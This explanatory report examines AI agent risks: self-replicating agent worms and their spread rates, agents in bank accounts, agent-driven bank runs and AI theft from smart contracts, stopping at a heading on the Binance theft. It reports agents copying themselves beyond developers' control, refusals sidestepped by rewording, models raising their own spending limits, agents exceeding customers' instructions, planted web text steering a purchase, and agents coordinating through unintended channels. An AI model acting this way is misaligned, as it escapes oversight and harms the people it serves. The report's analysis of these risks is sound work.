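Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, thinks agents could find their own servers. In the Associated Press story, he describes an AI system that contacts a cloud company and arranges to run on the company's hardware. The system's developer could then no longer turn it off. Whoever was paying for the server might not know the system was there, or the system might be paying for itself. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting hold of money.

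His argument leaves out the difficult step of obtaining the model's weights. An agent built on a commercial model can rent a server, but it can't run there independently without those weights, which the developer has strong reasons to protect. It could instead install a freely available model, as the Claude and GPT agents did for Palisade, but that model would be less capable than the agent's own.

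John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, considers an internet takeover unlikely any time soon. He told the Associated Press that the most capable models need massive data centres, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that such a model could replicate on other systems. Air and colleagues had published evidence of replication four months earlier, but only for models small enough to run on one or two chips.

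Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, calls the need for computing power a "leash" that ordinary botnets never had. Hijacked cameras cost their controller almost nothing, he told Sabin, but an AI swarm needs a model and somewhere to run it. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut off its access, while running a free model requires somebody to pay for the hardware.

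Cost is probably a weaker restraint than the risk of being noticed. Air and colleagues price two of the chips that ran their largest model at $5–8 an hour. At that rate, a server with eight such chips, enough for the trillion-parameter example, costs $20–32 an hour, and a hundred servers cost roughly $48,000–77,000 a day. A successful ransomware gang could afford that for a while. But renting the servers would leave a trail of accounts and payments, and a cloud company could shut them all down at once. Hijacked servers would avoid the bill, but their owners might notice that expensive machines had slowed down.

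### Growth, persistence and coordination

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. That average is

R = s × k

where s is the chance that one attempt produces a working copy and k is the number of attempts a copy makes before its removal. In the Palisade experiments, s for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 19% on the first target to 6% at the third link in the chain. At 6%, a copy needs 17 attempts to replace itself. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts at that pace would take between 8 and 17 hours. Companies typically need far longer to detect an intruder. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days.

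A copy could make 240 to 480 attempts in 10 days, so the worm would grow even if only one attempt in a few hundred succeeded. However, this calculation assumes an endless supply of suitable targets. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, because few servers on the internet have the right chips and even fewer are easy to break into. Refusals could also slow the worm. At the third link, 327 of 421 runs ended in a refusal, which would bring s down to 1.4%. But rewording the task sometimes avoided a refusal, and an attacker could train the refusals away.

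Household devices are far more numerous but slower. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on them to take days to double its number of copies. If it doubled every three days, it would take about eight weeks to spread from one device to 600,000. Defenders would have time to act if they noticed the early infections.

There is less evidence about persistence. The Palisade runs ended when the new copy responded, so they didn't test whether it would survive a restart or a patch. RepliBench includes tasks on persistence, and in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten attempts at each task, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. If the attempts were independent, a 7% chance of success on each would be enough to succeed more than half the time within ten attempts.

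An agent's advantage over older malware is that it might look for another way in after the owner has closed the first. Zhou and Freeman think an AI worm differs from a conventional one mainly in its ability to figure out unfamiliar devices. Bailey points out that older worms could already change their appearance and behaviour. He told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to do the same. Anthropic did not attempt this in its tests, but copies of the agent did leave notes that helped later copies set up models more efficiently.

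Coordination looks like a smaller obstacle. In July, about 1,200 agents organised themselves through a service that OpenAI had not intended for messaging. In a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed, its agents used a public wiki as a message board, so agents don't need a developer's internal systems to communicate. Coordinating millions of unreliable home devices would be harder, but an attack may not require it. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause meaningful disruption.

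### How earlier botnets ended

Botnets with hundreds of thousands or even millions of machines have existed for years without AI agents.

| Botnet | Size | Damage | What stopped or limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker (from 2008) | Several million Windows computers | It disrupted some public bodies and companies, but its controllers made little use of most of the machines | Microsoft had already issued a patch, and an industry group blocked the web addresses that delivered its orders |
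| Mirai (2016) | More than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak | It made Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other sites unreachable for many users | Internet providers restricted infected customers, and its creators pleaded guilty in 2017 |
| Four botnets (to March 2026) | More than 3 million devices in total | Hundreds of thousands of attacks, some with demands for money | Coordinated action by American, German and Canadian authorities |

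凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's forecast, gives the sizes of Mirai and the four recent botnets. The three million devices in the recent botnets were mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, and made up well under 1% of the billions of devices online.

Mirai had a large effect for its size because it overwhelmed Dyn, a company that translated website names into internet addresses for many large sites. The attackers were aiming at Sony's PlayStation Network, and Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget. That is only one company's share of the damage, but it is far below Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet could come closer to that figure only by disabling services that much of the economy depends on and keeping them down.

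Cutting off Conficker's orders made it far less dangerous, but infected computers remained online for years because their owners never cleaned them. Blocking orders might work less well against an AI worm, since a copy with its own model could continue without them. This is why Zhou and Freeman think an AI worm would be hard to shut down.

A worm without a central controller still needs poorly secured devices and an internet connection. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and temporarily limit them to a short list of safe websites, an approach that worked well against Mirai. It also cites a British law that bans easily guessed default passwords on such devices. Bailey agrees that the solution is mostly familiar measures such as patching, isolation and good passwords.

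### The forecast since September

As of late November 2026, Amodei does not appear to have revised his forecast. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* repeated it that month with its original timeframe of 6–12 months.

Anthropic's October research supports a narrower claim than his, since it describes slow replication on cheap devices and he wrote of the entire internet. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the company as saying that its experiments had not shown replication through commercial data centres. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that they also had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

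Some news stories made the October projection sound firmer than it was. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman gave that date only for small models matching GLM-5.2's results in simplified tests.

Outside experts disagree about the timing and how much it matters. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have picked the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried, but acknowledged that Anthropic may know more than he does. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "vendor exaggeration" in the October post, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats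 the scenario as hypothetical and thinks nobody yet knows how likely it is.

Anthropic's projection for small models is for the end of December, more than two months before Amodei's period begins. Even if it proves right, those models may still fail at the harder task of breaking into ordinary devices that nobody has prepared for them and staying there once people try to remove them.

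## Agents inside bank and brokerage accounts

An agent needs access to only one account to move a person's money, and some customers now grant that access themselves. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can help with household finances. By late October several of the largest American banks were trying to keep Muse and its rivals out of customers' accounts. Unnamed insiders were also telling reporters that some agents had done things nobody had asked for.

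### Four ways into an account

The simplest way for a customer to give an agent access to her account is to share her password or let the agent use a browser where she has already logged in. The agent then has all her permissions, and the bank has no separate log of the agent's actions, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out. If the bank texts her a security code, she can pass that on too.

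An open banking connection gives the agent much less access. The customer approves the connection, often on the bank's website, and the bank issues a token that lets a data company such as Plaid collect her balances and transactions. The agent gets them from the data company. An agent can also pay with a card stored in a browser or a shop account. The newest arrangement is a payment scheme built for agents, in which the agent identifies itself and shows what the customer approved.

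| Way in | What the bank sees | What the agent can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's password | A login and instructions that appear to come from her | Almost anything she can do online, including transfers |
| An approved read-only connection | Requests from a known data company, under a token the bank can cancel | View balances and past transactions, but not move money |
| A stored card | An ordinary purchase, with the shop, the amount and the time | Buy things up to the card's limit |
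| A payment scheme for agents | A purchase labelled as an agent's, with evidence of the customer's approval | Buy what the approval covers |

A connection through Plaid can be broader than the table suggests. Many people connect by giving Plaid their bank login, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

Banks can sometimes recognise an agent that uses a customer's password, perhaps because it connects from an unfamiliar computer or clicks faster than a person would. According to Gulf News, an industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. This claim is hard to verify because a bank can't count the agents it fails to notice. An agent running in the customer's own browser on her own computer would be especially hard to spot.

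Even when a bank spots an agent, it may not know whose orders the agent is following. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell an agent acting for a customer from one that has exceeded its instructions. In June, two industry leaders said this is because banks designed their fraud and identity checks for human customers, not for software acting in their place (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

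### How a payment scheme for agents works

When an agent pays with a stored card, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Visa, Mastercard and Google have all announced schemes meant to address it. Google's scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), centres on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what somebody agreed to. The signature shows which key signed the record, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the record afterwards.

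Suppose the manager of the dental clinic wants 20 boxes of gloves for at most £480, delivered by Friday, and won't be available when the agent finds them. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The manager tells the agent what she wants, and the agent writes out its understanding of the order.
2. She checks that text and approves it on her phone, which signs an "intent mandate". This records the goods, the price limit and the time when the approval expires.
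3. The agent takes the mandate to a shop. The shop checks the signature, the expiry time and whether its offer fits the description. If it isn't sure, it can insist that she confirm the choice herself.
4. The shop signs a record of the exact basket and price, which commits it to that offer.
5. The card network and the bank receive a "payment mandate". It tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present for the purchase.
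6. The bank runs its usual checks on the card and the account. It can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the manager to confirm.

If she is available at the time, she signs the final basket instead of a general description, which leaves much less room for error.

The signed records would help settle a dispute. If the agent bought gift cards, anyone could see that the purchase didn't match the order. The records help less when the purchase fits the description but is still bad. A planted sentence on a web page might steer the agent to a dishonest shop that sells useless gloves for £480, and every signature would still be valid.

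The agent must also be unable to change the limits. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* describes research from Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on a digital-currency wallet without a person's consent. AP2 avoids this weakness as long as the signing key stays on the owner's phone and the agent can't operate the phone.

None of this protects a customer who gives the agent her bank password instead. Meta is developing a separate protocol, Poppy, that would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognise legitimate agents, but criminals would have no reason to identify theirs.

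### What the banks found in October 2026

Much of what the public knows about agents in bank accounts comes from an Axios report of 22 October that relied heavily on unnamed sources. They said banks had found outside agents working in customers' accounts, and that some had phoned call centres and some appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Reuters separately confirmed, through two unnamed sources, that major banks were blocking agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* makes clear that the claim about agents going beyond their instructions came only from Axios.

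In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills said that in many cases customers had shared their passwords, against the bank's terms. In others, Axios found evidence of apparently unauthorised actions, such as an agent calling a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Mills said that the agents weren't hacking accounts or emptying them.

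Neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money. Axios didn't say how many accounts were affected either.

Banks have said more on the record about what they won't allow than about what agents have done. Only Charles Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion of clients' assets, gave numbers. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

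| Institution | What it has done | Who says so | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials | Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and a spokeswoman | Read-only data through approved companies |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks outside agents that try to log in for clients | Wurster | A trial connection that can't move money |
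| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions | A company statement | Limited read-only access |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access and wants a person to authorise money leaving an account | The Financial Times on the restrictions, chief executive Brian Moynihan on human approval | Read-only connections |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents | Unnamed sources | Not reported |
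| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk | Its terms from 24 November | Use of an agent with the customer's login |

Morgan Stanley's denial is consistent with the report that it blocks agents, because a bank can block them as a precaution. But the denial is evidence that not every bank on Axios's list had found agents misbehaving.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the October reports some official support in a speech in Milan on 16 November. He said large banks were encountering agents that tried to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks couldn't verify the customers' consent. But he was passing on what banks had reported, and according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he named no banks and gave no number of incidents.

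Agents are confirmed to have at least tried to log in to accounts at Schwab. Some agents allegedly exceeded their instructions, but this is unconfirmed and hard to judge without the customers' conversations with them. A customer who told an agent to "sort out this charge" might not expect it to phone the bank, but the agent could reasonably treat the call as part of the task.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected that most of the activity came from agents that customers had authorised. He wrote that the activity might break the banks' terms but was in no way a cyberattack. He urged banks to support such agents and suggested read-only access for banks that wanted limits, which is close to what most of them already offered.

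### A shared password under American law

Alongside JPMorgan's restrictions, Dimon warned that customers who let agents into their accounts should understand there is "a liability transfer". Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* says customers would be highly unlikely to get their money back if an agent did something wrong. The main federal rule supports this in most cases, with important exceptions.

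Suppose an American customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to review her spending. The agent finds $20,000 in savings that earn 0.1% and, without asking her, moves the money to a new account in her name at another bank that pays 4%.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", a term that covers passwords as well as cards. This exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

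The customer never gave the agent authority to move her savings, which meets one part of the definition of an unauthorised transfer. But she supplied the password, and the bank can argue that she benefited, because she still owns the $20,000 and now earns about $800 a year on it instead of $20. The transfer almost certainly doesn't count as unauthorised, even though she didn't want it.

If the agent had sent the money to a stranger by mistake, she would have received no benefit, but she would probably still be liable because she had given the agent her password. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives a card or code to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for any transfers that exceed the authority given, until the consumer notifies the bank.

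| What happened | Likely result under Regulation E |
| --- | --- |
| The agent moved the savings to her own account elsewhere | Not unauthorised, because she benefited and had supplied the password |
| The agent sent the savings to the wrong person | Probably not unauthorised, because she had supplied the password |
| The agent did so after she had told the bank to stop accepting it | Unauthorised |
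| A criminal's fake assistant tricked her into giving it the password | Unauthorised, because the criminal obtained the password by fraud |
| A stranger's planted text made her genuine agent pay him | Unsettled |

The last case is difficult because the thief never had her password. A bank could argue that she gave it to the agent willingly and that the agent made the transfer. She could argue that the thief used fraud to get the benefit of her password, which the commentary's exception for fraud is meant to cover. If she won and had reported the loss promptly, she would get back all or nearly all of her money.

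It is also unclear whether an agent can be a "person" under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court could find that the customer started the transfer, using the agent as a tool, or that the company running the agent started it. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect litigation over such questions.

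Banks are trying to settle by contract who is liable for an agent's actions. Under JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's terms are similar. Ally Bank and Citi have also warned customers about liability. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such warnings don't automatically override federal law. Customers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

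The new terms therefore change little in the ordinary case of a shared password, where the customer already bears the loss. A bank would have a weak legal argument if it relied on those terms after a customer had told it to stop accepting an agent.

Regulation E also generally doesn't cover transfers made to buy or sell securities through a registered broker, so it would not help someone whose agent made an unwanted trade. It doesn't cover business accounts either.

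### The same transfer in Britain

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which are based on an EU directive, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she and her bank had agreed. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Its record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

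If an AI agent asked to review a customer's spending sent her savings to the wrong person, she would start with a stronger case for a refund in Britain than in the United States. She could argue that she never consented to the payment. But British customers must also take reasonable steps to keep their login details safe, and she would bear the whole loss if she had failed to do so intentionally or through gross negligence. Her bank would argue that giving her password to an AI agent was such a failure. She might get no refund in either country, though the bank would have to prove more in Britain.

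An agent with only a password would often be unable to make an online payment, because British and EU banks normally have to ask for a second proof of identity, such as approval in the bank's app. A customer who approves the request without reading it has a much weaker case for a refund.

Britain and the EU also have a safer way for other companies to make payments. A licensed payment firm can start a payment from a customer's account with her consent. The customer's bank normally refunds an unauthorised payment and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. An agent connected to such a firm could pay bills without an unrestricted login. The dental clinic would benefit too, because the British rules protect very small businesses in much the same way as consumers.

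Since October 2024, British banks have also generally had to reimburse customers up to £85,000 if a scammer tricks them into sending a domestic bank transfer. The rule is designed for cases where the customer is deceived, so it is unclear whether it would help someone whose agent was deceived while she was asleep.

### Who profits from the cheap deposits

Besides security, banks have a financial reason to keep agents out. They pay very little interest on many accounts and earn more by lending or investing the money. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could continually move households' cash to better-paying accounts. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. At those rates, $10,000 would earn about $10 a year in an average checking account and $330–500 in one of the online accounts.

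One estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. If all of that came from the gap in interest rates, agents would have to move roughly $1–1.5 trillion. McKinsey estimated in 2025 that banks could lose as much as $170 billion in profits if they failed to adapt (Bloomberg, *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit*, 2025).

Schwab is particularly exposed to the commercial threat from outside agents that move customers' idle cash, because it relies heavily on income from that cash. Shares in Schwab and other brokers briefly fell when Meta launched Muse. The Daily Upside's *Schwab Shows No Wear from AI Agent Disruption in Robust Third quarter* reports that Schwab's business has not suffered so far and that it brought in $192.4 billion in net new assets in the third quarter. Schwab and JPMorgan are building their own AI tools. JPMorgan's, called Smart Cash,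 also moves customers' idle cash.

Banks also worry about losing contact with their customers. Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consultancy Capco, told American Banker in *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* that people may start opening their AI agent instead of the bank's app. That would make it harder for banks to sell them mortgages.

Charlie Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the idea of an AI-driven exodus "completely overdone" (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). He said customers could already move money quickly to a better account online, and most had not. But they may have been put off by the effort, which an agent would remove.

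People have moved large sums when technology made it easy, even without AI agents. Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund available through a payment app, had attracted $268 billion of idle cash by 2017, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*.

The commercial motive doesn't make the security concern false. Even a bank that didn't care about keeping cheap deposits would have reason to block an agent that logs in with a customer's password. The two motives should become easier to tell apart as safer connections appear. If a bank can verify a customer's consent to each transfer and still won't let her agent move money to a competitor, security will be a poor explanation for the refusal.

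Schwab's trial lets traders connect an AI model to the company's systems, but Schwab controls the login and the model can't move clients' funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). That limit is sensible for a first test, and it also protects Schwab's deposits. American regulators may influence what comes next. They are reconsidering a rule on open banking, including whether banks may charge other companies for access to customers' data.

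### How fast a bank could lose its deposits

Agents that gradually moved deposits to better-paying accounts would reduce banks' profits. A bank run is more dangerous, because a bank lends out or invests most of its deposits and can't turn all those loans and investments into cash at once. In his November speech, Barr warned that agents could detect a difference in interest rates or a sign of trouble and move money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in.

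The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank is the best benchmark for such a run. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. The bank had held about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, so customers withdrew roughly 24% of that in one day and would have withdrawn about 82% over two. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers had withdrawn $16.7 billion over ten days.

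Depositors didn't need AI agents to start the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Phones and social media let them spread the alarm and withdraw their money quickly. Regulators still had a night between the first wave of withdrawals and the second, and most of the $100 billion in the second wave never left the bank. If agents had sent all the requests within an hour on 9 March, regulators would not have had that night to intervene.

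The possible effect of agents depends on how many customers use them and how alike the agents are. In a simple model, the share of deposits that leaves is

outflow = a × q

where a is the share of deposits that agents can move and q is the share of that money they withdraw in response to the same event. If agents could move 30% of a bank's deposits and withdrew 80% of that, the outflow would be 24%, the same as Silicon Valley Bank's on its worst day. If they could move only 2%, even a complete withdrawal would have cost that bank about $3.5 billion.

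Outside agents can probably move almost no money at the largest American banks, since most of these banks now try to stop them. The October restrictions therefore reduce the risk of an agent-driven bank run, whatever the banks' motives. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and customers' inertia also make such a run unlikely soon.

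Silicon Valley Bank's customers also differed from ordinary households. Most were companies with large balances, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in each ownership category, so most households have little reason to withdraw their money when their bank is in trouble. An agent that understood this might leave the money where it was, but one that only looked for the best interest rate might move it anyway.

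Banks can slow withdrawals with daily transfer limits, and many already have them. A limit of $10,000 a day would spread the withdrawal of $50,000 over five days. It would do less to slow withdrawals by many customers with small balances, and customers might take a new limit as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

### Similar agents and one rumour

Many assistants run on models from the same few companies, so they are more likely to react alike. Suppose 100,000 customers of one bank have agents that can move their savings, and a false rumour about the bank appears online. Each agent has a 5% chance of treating the rumour as true and withdrawing the money.

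If the agents decide independently, about 5,000 of the bank's 100,000 customers leave, and almost always between 4,800 and 5,200. The bank can prepare for that. If all the agents run on the same model and react identically, there is a 95% chance that nobody leaves and a 5% chance that everyone does. The average is 5,000 in both cases, but only the second case can bring down the bank. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because their owners have different balances and give them different instructions.

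Financial regulators call this herding and have mostly discussed it in connection with trading. In February 2025 Barr warned that agents told to maximise profit might converge on strategies that amounted to coordinated market manipulation (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI’s short-term potential is overhyped*). In a November 2026 speech, he extended the concern to retail deposits.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that a trading model might learn that market stress creates chances to profit, and then act in ways that make stress more likely. The committee also warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and sell at the same time.

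In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published a report on monitoring AI in finance. The risks it covers include dependence on a few technology suppliers, markets that move together and cyberattacks. The report focuses on how financial firms use AI and gives little guidance on bank customers' personal agents.

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, has also pointed to concentration among technology providers and cyber threats. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists the concerns as cyberattacks, complex financing for AI companies and a possible fall in AI earnings, so the survey figure is little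 evidence of concern about agents in bank accounts.

Barr wants strict authentication, proof of the customer's consent to each action and technical limits on what an agent can do. Requiring consent to each transfer would slow a run, because thousands of people would have to look at their phones and decide. It would also remove much of the convenience that makes people want an agent to manage their savings.

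Nobody has yet traced a bank run to AI agents, so there is no real-world measurement of q. Regulators could get a first estimate by giving the most popular assistants control of simulated savings accounts, showing them the same false rumour about a bank and counting how many withdraw the money. Repeating the test with different wording would show whether the assistants tend to withdraw together.

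## Theft by agents, and money that agents hold themselves

A bank can refuse an agent's login or hold a suspicious payment. Most cryptocurrencies work without a bank, which makes them easier to steal with software and easier for software to own.

### Why cryptocurrency suits software

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin or Ether exists as entries in a blockchain, a public ledger kept in sync across thousands of computers. Each entry assigns coins to an address, and anyone with that address's private key, a long secret number, can spend them. A wallet is a program or device that stores these keys and uses them to sign transfers.

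An intruder who copied a wallet key from the dental clinic's computer could send the clinic's coins to his own address within minutes. The network would check that the signature was valid, but not who had made it. The clinic would have no bank to call, and nobody could reverse the transfer.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible transfers and accounts that require no identification among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. The survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spanning several universities. An agent would struggle to pass a bank's identity check, but any program can create its own key and address in a fraction of a second.

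Software can also hold the money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that stores coins and pays them out by its own rules, with no person approving each payment. People use smart contracts to trade and lend. The contracts' code is often public, so a thief can study it for mistakes. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service built on smart contracts.

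### Agents against vulnerable contracts

At the end of 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published tests of how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They worked in a research programme supported by Anthropic and ran every attack on a simulated copy of a blockchain, so nobody lost real money. An agent received a contract's code and had an hour to write a program that would leave the agent with more coins than it started with.

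| Test | Contracts | Contracts robbed | Simulated haul | New or replayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten models, up to eight tries each | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million | Replays of real thefts from 2020 to 2025 |
| The three best models, on later thefts only | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million | Replays, but of thefts that happened after the models' training data ended |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, one try each | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 | New flaws |

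The $550.1 million is the least informative of these figures, because accounts of old thefts are public and the models may have learned from them in training. The second test mostly removes that problem, but it still uses contracts that human thieves had already exploited for profit.

For the third test, the researchers started with 9.4 million contracts that appeared on one blockchain over six months. They kept those that handled a standard type of token, had published code, had traded recently and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Both agents found two flaws that nobody had reported. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's reward credited the user with new tokens. The other contract let strangers claim fees that belonged to someone else.

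People were also looking for these flaws. An anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk in the first contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

In simulations of thefts from 2025, the amount stolen doubled every 1.3 months over a year. A few contracts holding large sums strongly influence that trend. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million total from a single contract, and two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. A model that happens to exploit one of them looks far more dangerous than a model that doesn't. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that outliers dominate the totals, and they expect the growth to level off.

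The simulation also made theft easier than it would be on a live blockchain. Each agent began with a million coins, which in Ether would have been worth about $2.3 billion at the price in late October 2026. A real thief would have to borrow the money, though some blockchain services lend large sums for the length of a single transaction. Each agent also had the simulated blockchain to itself, whereas on a live one a competitor can take the money first.

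### When such theft pays

A thief who scans contracts in bulk makes, on average,

profit per contract = q × v − c

where q is the share of contracts that he can rob, v is the average haul and c is the cost of one scan. For GPT-5 on the new contracts, q was 2 in 2,849, v was $1,847 and c was $1.22. Each scan therefore brought in about $1.30 and made a profit of about 8 cents. The whole exercise cost $3,476 and made $218, or $1.06 for every dollar spent, before counting anyone's time.

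A margin that thin could easily have been a loss. If a rival had emptied the richer contract first, the other flaw would have brought in about $1,200, and the thief would have lost nearly $2,300. Two successes are also too few to establish a rate. At 95% confidence, the true average for a batch of this size could be from 0.24 to 7.2 flaws. At $1,847 each, revenue would be between about $450 and $13,300.

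Small improvements would change the result just as easily. If a cheap filter had ruled out half the contracts without missing either flaw, each dollar would have returned $2.13. The number of tokens a Claude model needed for a successful exploit also fell by about two-thirds in the six months before the tests. A thief's costs wouldn't necessarily fall as much, because nearly all the money goes on scans that find nothing.

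When attacks cost little, people with less money also become worth attacking. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) quotes Ryan Kirkley, who runs the payments company Global Settlement Network. He said hackers used to have little reason to spend time on one person worth $20,000, but "now I can have an agent that goes after everyone." If each attempt cost $10 (an illustrative assumption), stealing $20,000 once in every 2,000 attempts would cover the cost.

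### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, without relying on a flaw in a smart contract. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The previous record was the $1.5 billion stolen from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

The best account of the method is Binance's own initial report of 3 November, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months* summarise:

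- In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered installation program while trying to set up an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the incident exposed information about his job and his colleagues.
- In September someone posing as a project director offered another engineer a job. After two rounds of interviews, including a live video call, the engineer downloaded an "assignment" to his work computer. It contained malicious code that Binance's security tools missed.
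- On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of these engineers had permission to deploy software.
- On 29 October the attackers used his permission to reach the service that signs Binance's transactions. They then emptied its hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly.

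Binance found no evidence that anyone had copied its private keys, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). The attackers didn't need to copy them because they could get Binance's own systems to sign the transfers. Protecting a key from being copied does little to prevent theft if an intruder can reach the software that uses it.

Some details remain uncertain. Binance's report says the wallets were drained over nearly four hours, while an earlier Financial Times report, cited in The Week's *Binance hack*, said it took no more than 30 minutes. The analytics firm Chainalysis valued the stolen coins at $5.9 billion at the time of the theft, while Binance valued them at $6.3 billion. Binance has said it will bring in outside security firms to review the attack.

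The FBI says North Korea "was responsible" for the theft (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It names a hacking campaign called TraderTraitor, which investigators also connect to the Bybit theft. The analytics firm TRM Labs reached the same conclusion "with high confidence". North Korea denies involvement (Associated Press, *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack*, 2026). President Trump said at first that "we don't know if it's North Korea", but on 12 November the Justice Department attributed the theft to members of the North Korean military.

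### What part AI played in it

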